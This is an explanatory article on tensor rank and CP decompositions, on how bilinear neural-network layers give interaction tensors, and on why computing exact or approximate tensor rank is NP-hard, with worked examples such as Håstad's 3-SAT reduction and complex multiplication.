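# Tensor rank, NP-hardness and the search for few-term explanations of neural networks

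## What does it mean to explain a layer's interactions with few terms?

Tensor rank is the smallest number of simple terms that add up to a given array of numbers. For a matrix, which has two indices, it is the ordinary rank from linear algebra, and a computer can find it quickly. For arrays with three or more indices, finding it is NP-hard, which means, very roughly, that no fast method gets every case right unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The definition dates from 1927, and for decades it mattered mainly to people who analysed multi-way data or looked for faster ways to multiply. More recently it has come up in work on neural networks, because certain layers can be written exactly as three-way arrays. A short sum of simple terms would be a short account of what such a layer computes.

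### Matrices, tensors and rank-one terms

A matrix of rank one is a multiplication table. Its rows are labeled with a list of numbers u and its columns with a list v, and the entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. This table is the outer product of u and v, written u ⊗ v. A 1,000 × 1,000 table of this kind takes 2,000 numbers to write down instead of a million. Every other matrix is a sum of such tables, and its rank is the smallest number of tables needed.

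A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A matrix has two indices, and a tensor with three is a block of entries Tᵢⱼₖ. The outer product of three vectors u, v and w is the block with entries uᵢvⱼwₖ, and a block of this form is called a rank-one term. Hillar and Lim (2013), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, define the rank of a tensor as the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it, which for a matrix is the usual matrix rank. Any sum of rank-one terms that equals the tensor, whether or not it uses the fewest possible, is a canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition. Applied work often uses the name for sums that only approximate the tensor, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) do in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, but tensor rank is defined by exact sums.

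The rank of a matrix never exceeds its number of rows or columns, but with a third index, the rank of a tensor can exceed all its dimensions. A 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank three appears below. Tensors also differ from matrices in whether their terms are unique. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) equals both (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) + (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1) and ½(1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) + ½(1, −1) ⊗ (1, −1), and there are infinitely many other ways to split it, with nothing in the matrix to favour one over another. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) explains that with three indices, mild conditions are enough to make the terms unique, apart from their order and the scaling of the vectors inside each term. This uniqueness is a large part of the appeal for anyone who hopes to interpret the terms.

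### How a bilinear layer becomes a tensor

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x and returns another list y. The usual kind multiplies x by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number; the function ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero. A bilinear layer gets its nonlinearity from multiplication instead:

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

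The matrices L and R each turn x into a list of m numbers. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and D mixes the m products into the outputs. Each product is a hidden unit (papers also say neuron, channel or atom), and m is the width of the layer. Written out for output i, the formula is

yᵢ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ (Σⱼ Lₕⱼxⱼ)(Σₖ Rₕₖxₖ) = Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ xⱼxₖ, where Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ.

The array T is the interaction tensor. Its entry Tᵢⱼₖ is the weight on the product of inputs j and k in output i. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) uses the same form but appends a constant 1 to x, so the layer can also produce linear and constant terms.

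For a single hidden unit h, the summand Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ is an outer product of three vectors: column h of D, row h of L and row h of R. Each hidden unit is therefore one rank-one term, and the weights of a layer of width m already give an m-term CP decomposition without any search. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory of multiplicative layers on this correspondence. However, training does not guarantee that m is the smallest possible number of terms. A layer with a thousand hidden units might compute something that fifty could compute exactly, and inspecting its weights would not reveal this.

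Part of the tensor T also has no effect on the output. Inputs j and k matter only through the product xⱼxₖ, which equals xₖxⱼ, so the function depends only on the sum of the entries Tᵢⱼₖ and Tᵢₖⱼ. Symmetrisation replaces both entries with their average, ½(Tᵢⱼₖ + Tᵢₖⱼ). The discarded part, ½(Tᵢⱼₖ − Tᵢₖⱼ), changes sign when j and k are swapped, while xⱼxₖ does not, so its contributions cancel in pairs. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal, even if their L and R differ.

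Fixing a direction in the output, given by weights s₁, s₂ and so on, again produces a matrix. The sum of the outputs with these weights equals xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix called the interaction matrix for that direction. For a single hidden unit that multiplies the linear functions l·x and r·x, the symmetric matrix is ½(l ⊗ r + r ⊗ l). Every column of this matrix is a combination of l and r, so its rank is at most two.

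### A worked example: complex multiplication

A layer with four inputs a, b, c, d and two outputs, ac − bd and ad + bc, multiplies two complex numbers, because the outputs are the real and imaginary parts of (a + bi)(c + di). Computing them directly from these formulas takes four hidden units, one for each of the products ac, bd, ad and bc.

Three hidden units are enough if they compute ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), a trick often attributed to Gauss. The last product expands to ac + ad + bc + bd, and subtracting ac and bd leaves ad + bc.

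| Hidden unit | Row of L picks out | Row of R picks out | Weight in ac − bd | Weight in ad + bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | b | d | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | a + b | c + d | 0 | 1 |

For (1 + 2i)(3 + 4i), the three products are 3, 8 and 21, so the real part is 3 − 8 = −5 and the imaginary part is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10.

Could two hidden units do it? Suppose they could, and call their products p and q. Then ac − bd = αp + βq and ad + bc = γp + δq for some real numbers α, β, γ, δ. Choose real numbers s and t, not both zero, with sβ + tδ = 0; one linear equation in two unknowns always has such a solution. Multiply the first output by s and the second by t, and add. The q terms cancel, so

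s(ac − bd) + t(ad + bc)

is a multiple of the single product p.

The coefficients of this combination form a 2 × 2 matrix, with rows for a and b and columns for c and d. Its rows are (s, t) and (t, −s), so its determinant is −(s² + t²). This is negative for real s and t that are not both zero, so the matrix has rank two. But if p is a linear function of a and b times a linear function of c and d, its coefficient matrix is an outer product, which has rank at most one. This is a contradiction, so two products of this kind are not enough.

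A hidden unit does not have to separate the inputs this way. It could compute (a + c)(b − d), for example. The same argument works with the 4 × 4 interaction matrix. Its off-diagonal blocks are half the 2 × 2 matrix above and half its transpose, and its diagonal blocks are zero. Since the 2 × 2 matrix is invertible, the 4 × 4 matrix has rank four. One hidden unit contributes rank at most two, so three is the minimum for the layer as well as for the separated products.

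The proof uses a property specific to the real numbers only once, when it needs s² + t² to be positive. It fails if the weights can be complex, since s = 1 and t = i give zero. Two products are then enough, (a + bi)(c + di) and (a − bi)(c − di). Half their sum is the first output, and their difference divided by 2i is the second. *Tensor decomposition and homotopy continuation* (2015) gives the same ranks, two over the complex numbers and three over the reals. Matrix rank never depends on the number system in this way. Network weights are real, so a network needs three products.

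The same source gives a different set of three products: (a + b)c, b(c + d) and a(d − c). The first minus the second is ac − bd, and the first plus the third is ad + bc. So this tensor lacks the unique shortest decomposition that tensors often have. The rank determines how many terms a shortest explanation has, but in a case like this it doesn't determine which terms they are.

The tensor rank of the symmetrised interaction tensor can be larger than the number of hidden units the layer needs, because a symmetrised hidden unit, ½(l ⊗ r + r ⊗ l) with its output weights attached, is usually a sum of two rank-one terms. For example, three units suffice for complex multiplication, but the symmetrised tensor contains slices of matrix rank four, and a sum of three rank-one terms has no slice of rank above three. The smallest width of a layer is the smallest rank among all the tensors that share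 its symmetric part. Arefin and colleagues define a separate rank that counts symmetrised units directly.

Outside neural networks, people count terms to count multiplications. A CP decomposition of a bilinear operation gives a way to compute it with one multiplication of variable quantities per term; additions and multiplications by fixed constants are not counted. Dai and Lim (2022) point out in *Numerical stability and tensor nuclear norm* that Gauss's trick is useless for multiplying two ordinary complex numbers but useful when a, b, c and d are themselves large matrices, because multiplying matrices takes far more computation than adding them. Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight comes from the same kind of decomposition, and seven is the exact rank. The lower bound of three for complex numbers is the n = 2 case of a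 more general result. According to *Bounds on the real tensor rank of octonion multiplication* (2026), Fiduccia and Zalcstein proved in 1977 that an n-dimensional real number system in which nonzero elements never multiply to zero requires at least 2n − 1 multiplications.

### Why interpretability researchers want few terms

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, in terms a person can follow, what algorithm a trained network has learned. Much of the work on language models involves looking for features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to something recognisable. One recurring obstacle is that networks seem to represent more features than they have hidden units, which is called superposition. Some researchers suspect that the number of features could be exponentially large. Another recurring obstacle is that a list of features doesn't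 explain how one layer builds its features from those of the previous layer.

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed bilinear layers as a way around both. In a ReLU layer, each output is a linear function of the input multiplied by a switch that is either one or zero. Finding the switch settings requires running the layer, so explaining the layer by its switches is circular. In a bilinear layer, the multiplier Lx is a linear function of the input. If the input is p times one feature plus q times another, the output splits exactly into a part proportional to p², a part proportional to q², and a part from their interaction, proportional to pq. More features add more pairs. One can study each pair separately and add up the results, which is not possible for a ReLU layer. The hope was that a modest set of interactions would account for a huge number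 of features, much as a person can understand a program by reading its code without tracing every input.

Bilinear layers can also be used in practice. Sharkey cites earlier experiments by Noam Shazeer in which they did at least as well per parameter as ReLU layers in language models of about 120 million parameters. The type of layer they would replace holds about two thirds of the parameters in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

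A layer with 512 inputs still has 131,328 distinct pairs for every output (counting each input paired with itself), which is too many to read. A sum of a few terms is easier to understand. Each term consists of two linear functions and a list of output weights, and one sentence can describe it, such as "when these two patterns occur together, push the output in this direction." *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) applies the proposal to trained networks and describes a search for low-rank structure directly in the weights, without running the network on data. An explanation of this kind covers every possible input, including those absent from any test set.

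In the note, Sharkey suggests studying the largest entries of the tensor or applying a higher-order singular value decomposition, which extends a standard matrix method to tensors but does not look for the fewest rank-one terms. Sharkey did not propose computing the tensor rank. Taking the wish for a short explanation literally leads to minimal rank. Related methods aim for few terms in a different sense. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends to transformers a technique that splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces. The number of pieces active on any one input should be small, but the total can be large.

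### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer. NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check fast. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups.

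A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one usually takes another problem already known to be NP-hard and shows how to rewrite any instance of it as an instance of the new problem without making it much longer. The known problem might be deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Johan Håstad proved in 1990 that deciding whether a given tensor has rank at most a given number r is NP-hard over the rational numbers, and Hillar and Lim show that his argument also covers the real and complex numbers.

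Unless P = NP, the theorem therefore rules out a fast method that computes the exact rank of every tensor. This is a worst-case result, so one family of hard tensors is enough to make it true. Many individual tensors are easy, including the one for complex multiplication, whose rank was worked out above. The tensors inside trained networks may or may not include hard ones, so the general result does not by itself show that computing their ranks is hard. The theorem also covers only exact rank. Allowing a few extra terms, or a sum that only approximates the tensor, gives a different problem that needs its own theorem. Finally, "fast" refers to how running time grows with the tensor's size. The rank of a real tensor is always computable in principle, and for a small tensor the computation may even be practical.

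Also, NP-hardness rules out an efficient algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which is still unproven. Fortnow, writing in December 2026, called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. He was confident that the two classes differ but did not expect a proof in his lifetime. He also noted that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about.

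## Why is matrix rank easy to compute and tensor rank NP-hard?

### Why matrices are easy

Elimination, the schoolbook method for solving systems of linear equations, also finds the rank of a matrix. We pick any nonzero entry and subtract multiples of its row from the other rows until the rest of its column is zero. We then set that row aside and repeat with the remaining rows until they contain only zeros. The rank is the number of rows set aside. An n × n matrix needs at most n rounds, each changing at most n² entries, so the computation takes at most about n³ steps.

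Each round also removes a rank-one term. If the chosen entry is Mᵢⱼ, the term is the outer product of column j and row i, divided by Mᵢⱼ. Subtracting it lowers the rank by exactly one, whichever nonzero entry we choose. Removing terms greedily until the matrix is zero therefore always gives a shortest decomposition.

Measured data rarely have exactly low rank, and people then want the closest matrix that does. The singular value decomposition writes

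M = σ₁u₁ ⊗ v₁ + σ₂u₂ ⊗ v₂ + …

where the σ's are positive numbers in decreasing order, the u's have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the same holds for the v's. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, the first r terms add up to the best approximation of M among all matrices of rank at most r. The sum of squared errors is (σᵣ₊₁)² + (σᵣ₊₂)² + …. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has σ₁ = 4 and σ₂ = 2. Its best rank-one approximation has a 2 in every position, which is off by one in all four places, and the squared errors add up to 2² = 4. One computation covers every r, because the best approximation with r + 1 terms just adds a term to the best one with r. Hillar and Lim describe dropping the smallest terms as the standard way to find low-rank structure in a two-way table.

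Neither method has a counterpart that works for every tensor. Hillar and Lim prove that finding even the best approximation by a single rank-one term is NP-hard.

### What fails with a third index

A slice of a tensor is the matrix that remains after fixing one index. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one matrices whose linear combinations include every slice.

Matrix rank can be described in the same way. The slices of a matrix are its columns, and its rank is the smallest number of vectors whose linear combinations include every column. These can be any vectors, so the rank is the dimension of the space that the columns span, which elimination computes. The slices of a tensor also span a space whose dimension is just as easy to compute, but this dimension is only a lower bound on the tensor's rank. The slices must be built from rank-one matrices, and if the space contains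 too few of these to span it, or none, some must come from outside it.

For example, the two slices of the complex multiplication tensor span a two-dimensional space. By the determinant argument given earlier, every nonzero real combination of the slices has rank two, so this space contains no rank-one matrix. This is why the tensor has rank three rather than two over the reals.

A nonzero matrix has rank one when all its 2 × 2 determinants are zero, and each of these conditions is a quadratic equation in the entries. Linear equations are easy to solve, but quadratic ones can limit a variable to two values. Shitov (2016), in *How Hard Is the Tensor Rank?*, uses y² − y = 0, whose only solutions are 0 and 1. With variables limited to 0 and 1, a few more equations can express any logical formula. A proof that tensor rank is NP-hard has to construct a tensor that limits variables in this way.

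### Håstad's reduction: from a formula to a tensor

The 3-SAT problem starts from a formula such as

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃).

Each bracket is a clause of three literals, which are variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. It is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP.

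Håstad's *Tensor Rank is NP-complete* turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a tensor of size (2 + n + 2m) × 3n × (3n + m). The tensor has rank exactly 4n + 2m if some assignment satisfies the formula, and a larger rank if none does. A fast method for computing tensor rank would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT. The formula above has three variables and two clauses, so its tensor is 9 × 9 × 11 and the threshold is 16. If each clause uses three different variables, every entry in the tensor is 0, 1 or −1.

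The tensor has 3n + m slices, each with 2 + n + 2m rows and 3n columns. Each variable has its own pair of columns among the first 2n, and the last n are helper columns, one for each variable. The literal xᵢ becomes the vector with (1, 0) in its variable's pair of columns and zeros elsewhere. The literal "not xᵢ" becomes the vector with (1, 1) in the same pair and zeros elsewhere. For a clause with literals u₁, u₂ and u₃, these symbols also stand for the literals' vectors.

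| Slice | How many | Nonzero entries | Terms it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vᵢ | n | (1, 0) in row 1 and (0, 1) in row 2, in the columns of variable i | 2 |
| Sᵢ | n | a single 1 in row 1, in helper column i | 1 |
| Mᵢ | n | (1, 0) in row 1, in the columns of variable i; (0, 1) in row 2 + i, in the same columns, with a 1 in helper column i | 1 |
| Cₗ | m | u₁ in row 1; u₁ − u₂ and u₁ − u₃ in two rows that no other slice uses | 2 if the assignment makes the clause true, 3 if not |

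Splitting Vᵢ into two rank-one pieces amounts to setting the variable xᵢ to true or false. The nonzero part of Vᵢ is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has rank two. It can be split into a piece with (1, 0) in the first row and a piece with (0, 1) in the second, with zeros elsewhere. Another way is to take (1, 1) in the first row and zeros in the second, which leaves a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (0, 1), also of rank one. The first-row vector represents xᵢ in one of these splits and "not xᵢ" in the other.

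Each variable uses four terms whether it is true or false: two for Vᵢ and one each for Sᵢ and Mᵢ. If xᵢ is true, subtracting the first-row piece from Mᵢ leaves only row 2 + i, which takes one more term. If xᵢ is false, subtracting that piece leaves a −1 in row 1. Subtracting Sᵢ as well makes row 1 the negative of row 2 + i, so one more term is again enough.

Each clause saves one term when the assignment satisfies it. The three nonzero rows of Cₗ are linearly independent, so the slice needs three terms on its own. If the assignment makes u₂ true, the terms already include u₂ placed in row 1. Subtracting it from Cₗ turns row 1 into u₁ − u₂, which is a copy of another row, so two terms cover what is left. The same works for u₃. If u₁ is true, the subtraction makes row 1 zero, and two terms again cover the rest.

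In the example, take x₁ true, x₂ false and x₃ true. Without the helper columns, which contain only zeros here, the slice for the clause "not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃" has the rows

(1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1).

Because x₂ is false, the vector (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) in row 1 is available. Subtracting it turns the top row into (1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0), which matches the row below, so this clause needs only two terms. The other clause also needs only two, because it contains x₁, which is true. The V slices need 6 terms, the S slices 3, the M slices 3 and the clauses 4, for a total of 16. If all three variables were true, the clause of negations would need a third term, and the total would be 17.

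The eight possible clauses on x₁, x₂ and x₃, with each variable either negated or not, form an unsatisfiable formula because every assignment makes exactly one of them false. The reduction turns this formula into a 21 × 9 × 17 tensor of rank 29, one above the threshold of 28 for satisfiability. Because the gap is only one term, this reduction alone does not show that a nearly shortest decomposition is hard to find.

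### Why no other decomposition does better

Håstad shows that an unsatisfiable formula's tensor has no decomposition with as few as 4n + 2m terms, not even one that is unrelated to any assignment. His proof uses a lemma from a 1971 paper by John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr. By this lemma, if several slices of a tensor have rank one and are linearly independent, then some shortest decomposition contains all of them.

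In the 9 × 9 × 11 example, one can also slice the tensor by row number. Rows 3 to 9 each have nonzero entries in only one of the original slices, so they give seven independent slices of rank one. These use seven of the 16 terms, and the slices S₁, S₂ and S₃ use three more. The three V slices need all of the remaining six.

Håstad then shows that, for each variable, one can take these last terms to be a first-row piece (1, k), for some number k, and the rest of Vᵢ. No terms are left for the clauses, so every clause slice has to be a combination of terms already on the list. This is possible only if, for at least one variable, the piece (1, k) matches a literal in the clause, where k = 0 matches xᵢ and k = 1 matches "not xᵢ". Any other value, such as k = ½, matches no literal. Any 16-term decomposition therefore yields a satisfying assignment.

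The threshold grows with the size of the formula. It must do so unless P = NP, because Bhargava, Saraf and Volkovich (2021), in *Reconstruction Algorithms for Low-Rank Tensors and Depth-3 Multilinear Circuits*, found a polynomial-time method for computing the rank of real and complex tensors when that rank is below a fixed constant.

Anyone can check that a tensor's rank is at most r by adding up the r terms of a decomposition. Håstad also pointed out that there is in general no easily checked evidence that the rank is at least r, and so that no shorter decomposition exists, unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. (coNP is the class of questions for which a "no" has evidence that a computer can check fast.) So a researcher might find a fifty-term explanation of a layer, be right that no shorter one exists, and have no practical way to prove it, although simple lower bounds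 do provide such a proof for many individual tensors.

### From NP-hard to exactly how hard

Håstad stated the theorem for finite fields and for the rational numbers. (A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division; a finite field has finitely many elements, such as 0 and 1 with 1 + 1 = 0.) A tensor's rank can change with the field, so hardness over the rationals does not automatically carry over to larger fields. Hillar and Lim extended the theorem to the real and complex numbers. They keep the entries of the given tensor rational, so that a computer can read them, but let the terms contain any real or complex numbers. The short decomposition for a satisfiable formula needs only 0, 1 and −1, and the proof of the lower bound uses only ordinary arithmetic, so the threshold of 4n + 2m is correct in every field.

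NP-hardness is only a lower bound on difficulty. *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (Schaefer and Stefankovič, 2016) shows that deciding whether a tensor has rank at most r over a field is exactly as hard, up to polynomial factors, as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in that field.

Computing tensor rank is no harder than solving polynomial equations, because writing the tensor as a sum of r unknown terms gives one equation for each entry. For Håstad's 9 × 9 × 11 example with 16 terms, there are 891 cubic equations in 464 unknowns.

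The opposite direction uses the lemma on rank-one slices again. Consider a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, ?). Filling the blank with 6 gives rank one, and any other number gives rank two. Now build a tensor from two slices, the matrix with a 0 in the blank and a matrix with a 1 in the blank's position and zeros elsewhere. The second slice has rank one, so a shortest decomposition can include it. We can then add any multiple of it to the first slice without using another term, which is the same as filling the blank with any number. The tensor's rank is therefore one for the blank plus the smallest rank that any filling achieves, for a total of 2 here. A method for computing tensor rank would therefore also compute the lowest rank a matrix can have when its unknown entries are chosen freely.

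A matrix with unknown entries can encode an equation. The matrix with rows (1, 0, c), (0, 1, a) and (−1, b, 0) has determinant c − ab, so its rank is two if c = ab and three otherwise. Another 3 × 3 matrix does the same for c = a + b. Any polynomial equation breaks down into single additions and multiplications, and Schaefer and Stefankovič put one block for each of these along the diagonal of a large matrix. Further entries link the places where the same unknown occurs, so that each unknown contributes a slice of rank one. This gives a tensor and a number k such that the tensor has rank at most k exactly when the equations have a solution.

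### Rank depends on which numbers the terms may use

The equation x² = 2 has a real solution but no rational one, and x² = −1 has a complex solution but no real one. By the theorem, there must likewise be tensors whose rank depends on which numbers are allowed. The tensor for complex multiplication has rank three over the reals but two over the complex numbers. A small change to it gives a tensor whose rank differs between the rationals and the reals.

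Multiplying a + b√2 by c + d√2 gives (ac + 2bd) + (ad + bc)√2, so consider a layer with outputs ac + 2bd and ad + bc. Gauss's three products ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d) are enough here too. With real weights, two products will do:

(a + √2b)(c + √2d) and (a − √2b)(c − √2d).

Over the reals, two products are enough to compute ac + 2bd and ad + bc. Let P = (a + √2b)(c + √2d) and Q = (a − √2b)(c − √2d). Then (P + Q)/2 is ac + 2bd, and (P − Q)/(2√2) is ad + bc. For rational s and t, the combination s(ac + 2bd) + t(ad + bc) has a coefficient matrix with rows (s, t) and (t, 2s), whose determinant is 2s² − t². Since √2 is irrational, this determinant is nonzero unless s and t are both zero, so two products with rational weights are not enough, by the same argument as for complex multiplication. The rank is two over the reals and three over the rationals. A computer that rounds √2 to finitely many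 digits gets a two-term sum that is only approximately right.

The difficulty of computing the rank varies with the number system even more than the rank does. For most number systems, Schaefer and Stefankovič could also give an upper bound:

| Numbers allowed in the terms | Difficulty of deciding whether the rank is at most r, as of 2016 |
|---|---|
| A finite field | NP-complete |
| Complex numbers | NP-hard, and in AM if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true |
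| Real numbers | NP-hard, and in PSPACE |
| Rational numbers | at least as hard as for the reals, and perhaps undecidable |
| Integers | undecidable |

Over a finite field, the problem belongs to NP because the terms themselves are short evidence. The class AM is closely related to NP, but the person checking the evidence may first issue a random challenge. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it takes. Real tensor rank is in PSPACE, so it is computable, although the general methods are far too slow for large tensors.

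Real rank is not known to be in NP because the numbers in a list of terms, the natural evidence for a tensor's rank, may be too long to write down. If we start with 1, add it to itself to get 2, and then keep squaring to get 4, 16, 256 and so on, 31 equations define a number with more than 500 million binary digits. Schaefer and Stefankovič show that solutions to tensor rank problems can likewise require very complicated numbers, so a decomposition with few terms may still take many digits to write down.

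In the same year, Shitov proved a more general theorem that covers every integral domain. An integral domain is a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication in which nonzero elements never multiply to zero. Division need not be possible, so the integers qualify. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm, however slow, can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has an integer solution. Together with Shitov's theorem, this implies that no algorithm can compute the rank of every tensor if the terms may contain only integers. The result answered a question Teofilo Gonzalez and Joseph Ja'Ja' asked in 1980 about counting multiplications.

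Shitov also proved that symmetric rank is NP-hard to compute, for rational symmetric tensors and terms over any field that contains the rationals. A symmetric tensor keeps the same entries when its indices change places, and its symmetric rank is the smallest number of terms needed when each term uses the same vector for all three indices, up to a scalar factor. The problem is NP-hard even though this restriction leaves far fewer candidate terms. Hillar and Lim had conjectured this result, and some later papers cited them as if they had proved it.

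### What the mathematics of autumn 2026 changed

The largest change to the table above comes from one of the hundreds of open problems that AI systems settled in October and November 2026. OpenAI proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a rational solution (discussed in Gasarch 2026, *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*). Shitov had already shown that computing tensor rank over the rational numbers is equivalent to this problem, so rational tensor rank is undecidable, as Hillar and Lim had conjectured. This matters little for networks, because the relevant rank is the rank over the real numbers.

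The bound for the complex numbers depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of functions that govern how prime numbers are distributed. Pascal Koiran's proof of the bound tests a system of equations modulo random primes, and the hypothesis guarantees that there are enough suitable primes of manageable length. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis for one family of these functions, the Dirichlet L-functions (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) extended the method to further families. Koiran's argument requires the hypothesis for the functions attached to all number fields, and these proofs do not cover all of them.

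A weaker form of the hypothesis is probably enough. *Irreducibility Testing of Sparse Polynomials over Integers is NP-hard* (2026) reports that Cureton and Thorner proved, for every number field, that the function has no zeros with real part above 31/32. The full hypothesis would give 1/2. *Some applications of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to class groups* (Frei, Sofos and Widmer, 2026) uses such weaker statements to estimate the number of suitable primes. *3-manifold decision problems and Riemann hypotheses* (John Baldwin and Sivek, 2026) uses the recent results to remove the hypothesis from several theorems about how hard problems in topology are. The same substitution should work for Koiran's bound. The primes would be longer, but still of polynomial length, and complex tensor rank would then be in AM without any unproved assumption.

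The upper bound for the real numbers may also have improved. *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) cites an October paper by Alex Meiburg titled "∃ℝ ⊆ CH". The title means that problems equivalent to solving real polynomial equations, including real tensor rank, belong to the counting hierarchy, a class inside PSPACE built from problems of counting solutions. Real tensor rank would still be NP-hard.

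None of this weakens the hardness theorems. OpenAI's release of October 6 covered 372 open problems, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, noted that none of the results brings P versus NP closer to a solution. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n) steps, up to constants in the exponent. This is below the hypothesis's lower bound but still far from polynomial. The NP-hardness of tensor rank never depended on the hypothesis, but claims that used it to show that computing tensor rank takes exponential time now need another argument.

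The algorithm has no practical effect for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits into a computer. A faster method for 3-SAT would also not automatically speed up the computation of ranks, because Håstad's reduction turns formulas into tensors and a speed-up would require translating tensors into formulas. This is possible over the field with two elements, but it adds many variables. For the 9 × 9 × 11 example with 16 terms, exhaustive search has to set 464 unknown bits, while a direct translation into a formula adds a variable for each of 14,256 triple products.

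## Does accepting an approximate or slightly longer decomposition avoid the hardness?

Someone who wants to understand a layer rarely needs an exact decomposition with the fewest possible terms. If fifty terms are enough, a decomposition with sixty would still be useful, and so would one with fifty that reproduces the layer to within one percent. Håstad's theorem covers neither case, and the theorems that do still leave open whether many such decompositions can be found efficiently.

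### Allowing extra terms

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always approximate the rank of a three-index tensor to within a factor smaller than 1 + 1/1852. Swernofsky (2018), in *Tensor Rank is Hard to Approximate*, proved this over every field.

Swernofsky's proof simplifies Håstad's reduction. It starts from formulas with two literals per clause in which every variable occurs in exactly three clauses. A computer can quickly decide whether such a formula is satisfiable, but finding the smallest number of clauses an assignment can leave false is hard. In Swernofsky's tensor, each variable adds two terms to the rank, each true clause adds one, and each false clause adds two. A formula with 792 clauses has 528 variables, so the rank is 1,848 plus the smallest possible number of false clauses. Piotr Berman and Marek Karpinski had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in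 which some assignment leaves about 4 in 792 clauses false from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least about 5 in 792 false. The corresponding ranks are in the ratio 1,852 to 1,853. For a formula a thousand times larger, the gap is about a thousand terms instead of one, but the ratio is the same.

Because each variable occurs in at most three clauses, an extra term can fix at most one false clause. The extra term can make both literals of a variable available at once. With three occurrences, the better of the variable's two values already satisfies at least two of the clauses, which leaves at most one to fix. If the variable occurred in hundreds of clauses, a single extra term could fix all the false ones among them.

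Swernofsky's theorem rules out only guarantees of staying within about 1/1,852, or 0.05 percent, of the minimum number of terms. A method that always stayed within one percent of the minimum would not contradict it, nor would one that guaranteed at most twice the minimum.

Song, Woodruff and Zhong had earlier proved a related bound in *Relative Error Tensor Low Rank Approximation* (2017), assuming the exponential time hypothesis. They showed that for some constant c₀ > 1, whose value they did not give, distinguishing tensors of rank at most k from those of rank at least c₀k takes at least 2 to the power δk¹⁻ᵒ⁽¹⁾ steps, for some δ > 0. This is nearly exponential in k, since the exponent 1 − o(1) approaches 1 as k grows. The hypothesis has since been refuted, but if no 3-SAT algorithm is much faster than OpenAI's, the same reduction should still give a bound of the same form. Swernofsky's theorem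 assumes only P ≠ NP.

No known algorithm approximates tensor rank within a factor of two, and no known proof shows that doing so is NP-hard. In 2018 Swernofsky knew of no nontrivial approximation algorithm. The trivial algorithm decomposes each slice of an n × n × n tensor separately, which takes at most n² terms. If the slices are linearly independent, at least n terms are necessary, so the trivial algorithm is within a factor of n, or 512 for a 512 × 512 × 512 tensor.

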